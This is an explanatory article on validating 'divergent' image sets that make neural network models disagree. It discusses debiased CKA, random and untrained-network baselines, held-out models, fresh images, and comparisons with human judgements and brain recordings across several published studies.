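A debiased estimator works only if it is implemented correctly. *Maximally Disagreeing Images* gives a standard unbiased formula that requires the Gram matrices' diagonals to be zero, but it describes centred Gram matrices and doesn't mention removing the diagonals. Each row of a centred matrix sums to zero, so if the diagonals are left in, the correction terms vanish and the formula gives ordinary CKA. Any resulting bias must have been small on average, because the average CKA across the 20 models was only 0.087.

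The sixth check runs the whole search on models for which researchers already know the answer. They can take one network, make 20 copies and rotate each copy's embeddings at random. All 20 then have the same geometry, so a sound method should find no disagreement. CKA passes this test because it gives a score of 1 for any set of images. The cosine scores used by two teams in the Re-Align Challenge would fail, but they would still produce a list of the top 1,000 images.

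Repeating the search on untrained networks tests whether the images' pixels and the networks' designs are enough to produce the result. If the search picks mostly the same images, those images don't show that trained networks have learned different things. Saha and colleagues found that vision models largely pass this test, since trained and untrained networks gave mostly unrelated scores. For language models, the two sets of scores had a weak positive correlation, so some of the pattern may exist before training.

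### What human and brain data can add

The last check uses an outside criterion, such as human judgements or brain recordings. It can show whether a difference between models matters for perception, but a difference that fails this check isn't necessarily an artefact. Two models can arrange the same images in opposite ways and match people equally badly. Researchers should worry if a model clearly wins on one divergent set but loses its lead on another set made in the same way.

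Höfling et al. (2026), in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, argue that the usual measures may be good enough for finding models that predict brain activity, but not for showing that a model works like a brain. To show that, they suggest also checking whether the model reproduces the patterns of alignment between brain regions. Avitan and Golan found that fitting models to people's judgements can also hide the differences between the models.

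Human experiments are also slow, so using fewer images helps. The earlier eigen-distortion method uses two distortions for each model, or 32 for 16 models. Feather and colleagues propose starting with a single pair for the whole group, discarding the models that match people badly, and finding a new pair for the rest. If each round eliminated half of the models, 16 models would need only eight distortions. However, the result would depend heavily on the early rounds, because a good model that did badly on the first pair would not be tested again.

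Golan, Guo and colleagues recommend using a model's accuracy on optimised images to compare it with other models, not as an absolute measure of how human-like it is. The same caution applies to disagreement between models, since an average CKA of 0.45 on a divergent set doesn't mean that the models' similarity is that low on images in general.

### Fresh images test a rule, not a list

Whether researchers should test a divergent set on new images, as they would test a classifier on new data, depends on the claim. "These 1,000 photographs divide vision models" is a claim about a fixed list. Other photographs can't confirm or refute it, so the right test is to show the same photographs to held-out models.

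Held-out models alone can't establish as a general rule that photographs of a single kind of animal divide vision models more than mixed photographs do, because the 1,000 photographs might be unusual examples. Researchers would also need to test the rule on new photographs of dogs and on photographs of cats or birds, and compare each set with its own baseline.

Setting aside a random half of the images doesn't test a list of chosen images. If a researcher searches 25,000 photographs for divisive ones and then measures disagreement on the other 25,000, the second half will contain mostly ordinary photographs, so its low score isn't evidence about the chosen ones. To test the search method, the researcher has to run it on the second half with one group of models, then measure how much a different group disagrees on the images it selects.

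A rule is easiest to test if it can choose images without comparing models, as the small network trained by Ma and colleagues can. Researchers could use that network to pick 1,000 photographs from a new collection, then measure how much other models disagree about them. Those models would not have directly influenced the choice, provided none of them was used to train the network.

The two versions of the face experiment show why results from a single set of images can mislead. In 2022, Golan, Guo and colleagues showed one optimised set of faces to 30 people and found that the inverse-rendering network matched their judgements significantly better than any of the other five. They repeated the experiment with a second optimised set and 30 new people. Their statistical tests compared results across people, so each tested whether other people would judge the same faces in the same way, but not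 whether the same network would win with different faces.

The first result held for a second set of faces, but not in a larger experiment with retrained models. In that experiment, published in 2026, Guo and colleagues used 12 optimised sets of frontal faces, and inverse rendering no longer had a significant lead over the three networks trained on photographs. The choice of faces may explain the change, but the networks had changed too. For example, the newer inverse-rendering network was trained partly on greyscale images, while the older one was trained only on colour images.

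### Whether similarities persist across datasets

Ciernik and colleagues offer a way to tell whether a divergent set reveals new differences or enlarges familiar ones. Their 64 models form 2,016 pairs, and the pairs' CKA scores on one dataset correlated with their scores on another at 0.756 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.124 across combinations of datasets.

The correlation measures whether the pairs keep their relative positions and ignores any overall rise or fall. Three pairs of models show why this matters:

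| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Average CKA | Correlation with ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | – |
| Divergent set 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Divergent set 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | −1 |

Both divergent sets would get the same score in the Re-Align Challenge, which uses only the average similarity between models. But set 1 lowers the similarity of every pair of models equally, so the ranking of the pairs stays the same, while set 2 reverses it. Only set 2 reveals relationships between the models that don't show up with ordinary photographs.

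Researchers could calculate this correlation for a real divergent set and compare it with the correlation between two random baseline sets of the same size. Among Ciernik and colleagues' datasets, a value of 0.5 would be about two standard deviations below average. It wouldn't prove that the divergent set differs from ordinary datasets, because some of those, including medical images and photographs of aircraft, also produced rankings of the pairs very different from most of the others.

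The order persisted least consistently when one model was supervised and the other had learned from images and text, so a claim about how those two kinds of model differ needs testing on more than one collection of images.

### The cases side by side

The table compares the main cases. "Ignored changes" are changes to a model that do not affect the score used to choose or rate the images.

| Case | What the method maximised | Ignored changes | Held out | Baseline | Outside criterion |
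|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte: controversial digits and photographs | Confident, conflicting labels from two models | Any that preserve the outputs | No models | Ordinary test images | Human ratings |
| Cheung and colleagues: low-agreement photographs | Label disagreement among 1,355 models | Any that preserve the labels | No models | The full collections | None |
| Feather and colleagues: principal distortions | Variance of the models' log sensitivity ratios | Rotation, overall scale | No models | Random distortions, for the models of early vision | The researchers' own inspection |
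| Hosseini and colleagues: high- and low-agreement images | High or low agreement between models | At least the order of the units | Brain recordings | The two sets serve as each other's | Brain recordings |
| Re-Align: dog photographs | 1 minus average CKA on 25 proxies | Rotation, overall scale | Most of the official models | None | None |
| Re-Align: SSDE | Cosine distance after random projection, plus diversity | Embedding length | No models | None | None |
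| Saha and colleagues: aligned scores | Nothing, since it rates every image | Rotation | 5,000 photographs | Untrained networks | Human ratings, brain recordings |
| Guo and colleagues: face pairs | The true model's lead over its best rival | Rotation, overall scale | A third copy of each model | Random pairs from the same seeds | Judgements by 864 people |

No case passes every check, and the cases fall short in different ways. The face experiment has the most complete design, but its held-out networks are new copies of the same six models. The dog photographs were tested on a much wider range of other models but have no random baseline. The SSDE team chose its images using embeddings from the challenge's own suite of models, so its official scores came from those same models.

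Where researchers did test other models, some of the disagreement usually remained. The dog photographs kept nearly all of their score, the optimised faces identified new copies of the networks, and Saha and colleagues' scores from convolutional networks agreed with those from transformers. The result was more mixed for the images that Reznik and colleagues made, because other classifiers shared only part of the mismatch with people. So it would be wrong to dismiss divergent images in general as selection artefacts.

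The cases differ more in what they suggest about the source of the disagreement. The pictures of squares separated convolutional networks from attention models, and principal distortions separated AlexNet from ResNet50. Saha and colleagues found that the same photographs tend to divide models within each family. These findings can all be true, because a cluttered photograph can make all the models disagree with one another while a designed pattern splits them into two groups. But they make it risky to assume, as the dog team does, that strong disagreement across a large pool must come mainly from architecture.

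Results on the outside criteria were also mixed. Hosseini and colleagues found that models match the brain better on images where the models agree, while Saha and colleagues found little relation between the images on which networks agree and those on which people's brains agree. In the face experiment, the best model depended on the type of face. Each result could be correct for its own images and measure, so combining them would require testing the same models on the same images.

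Some of the missing checks would take little work. For example, the dog team could have obtained its baseline by making one more submission to the challenge, with 1,000 randomly chosen dog photographs.
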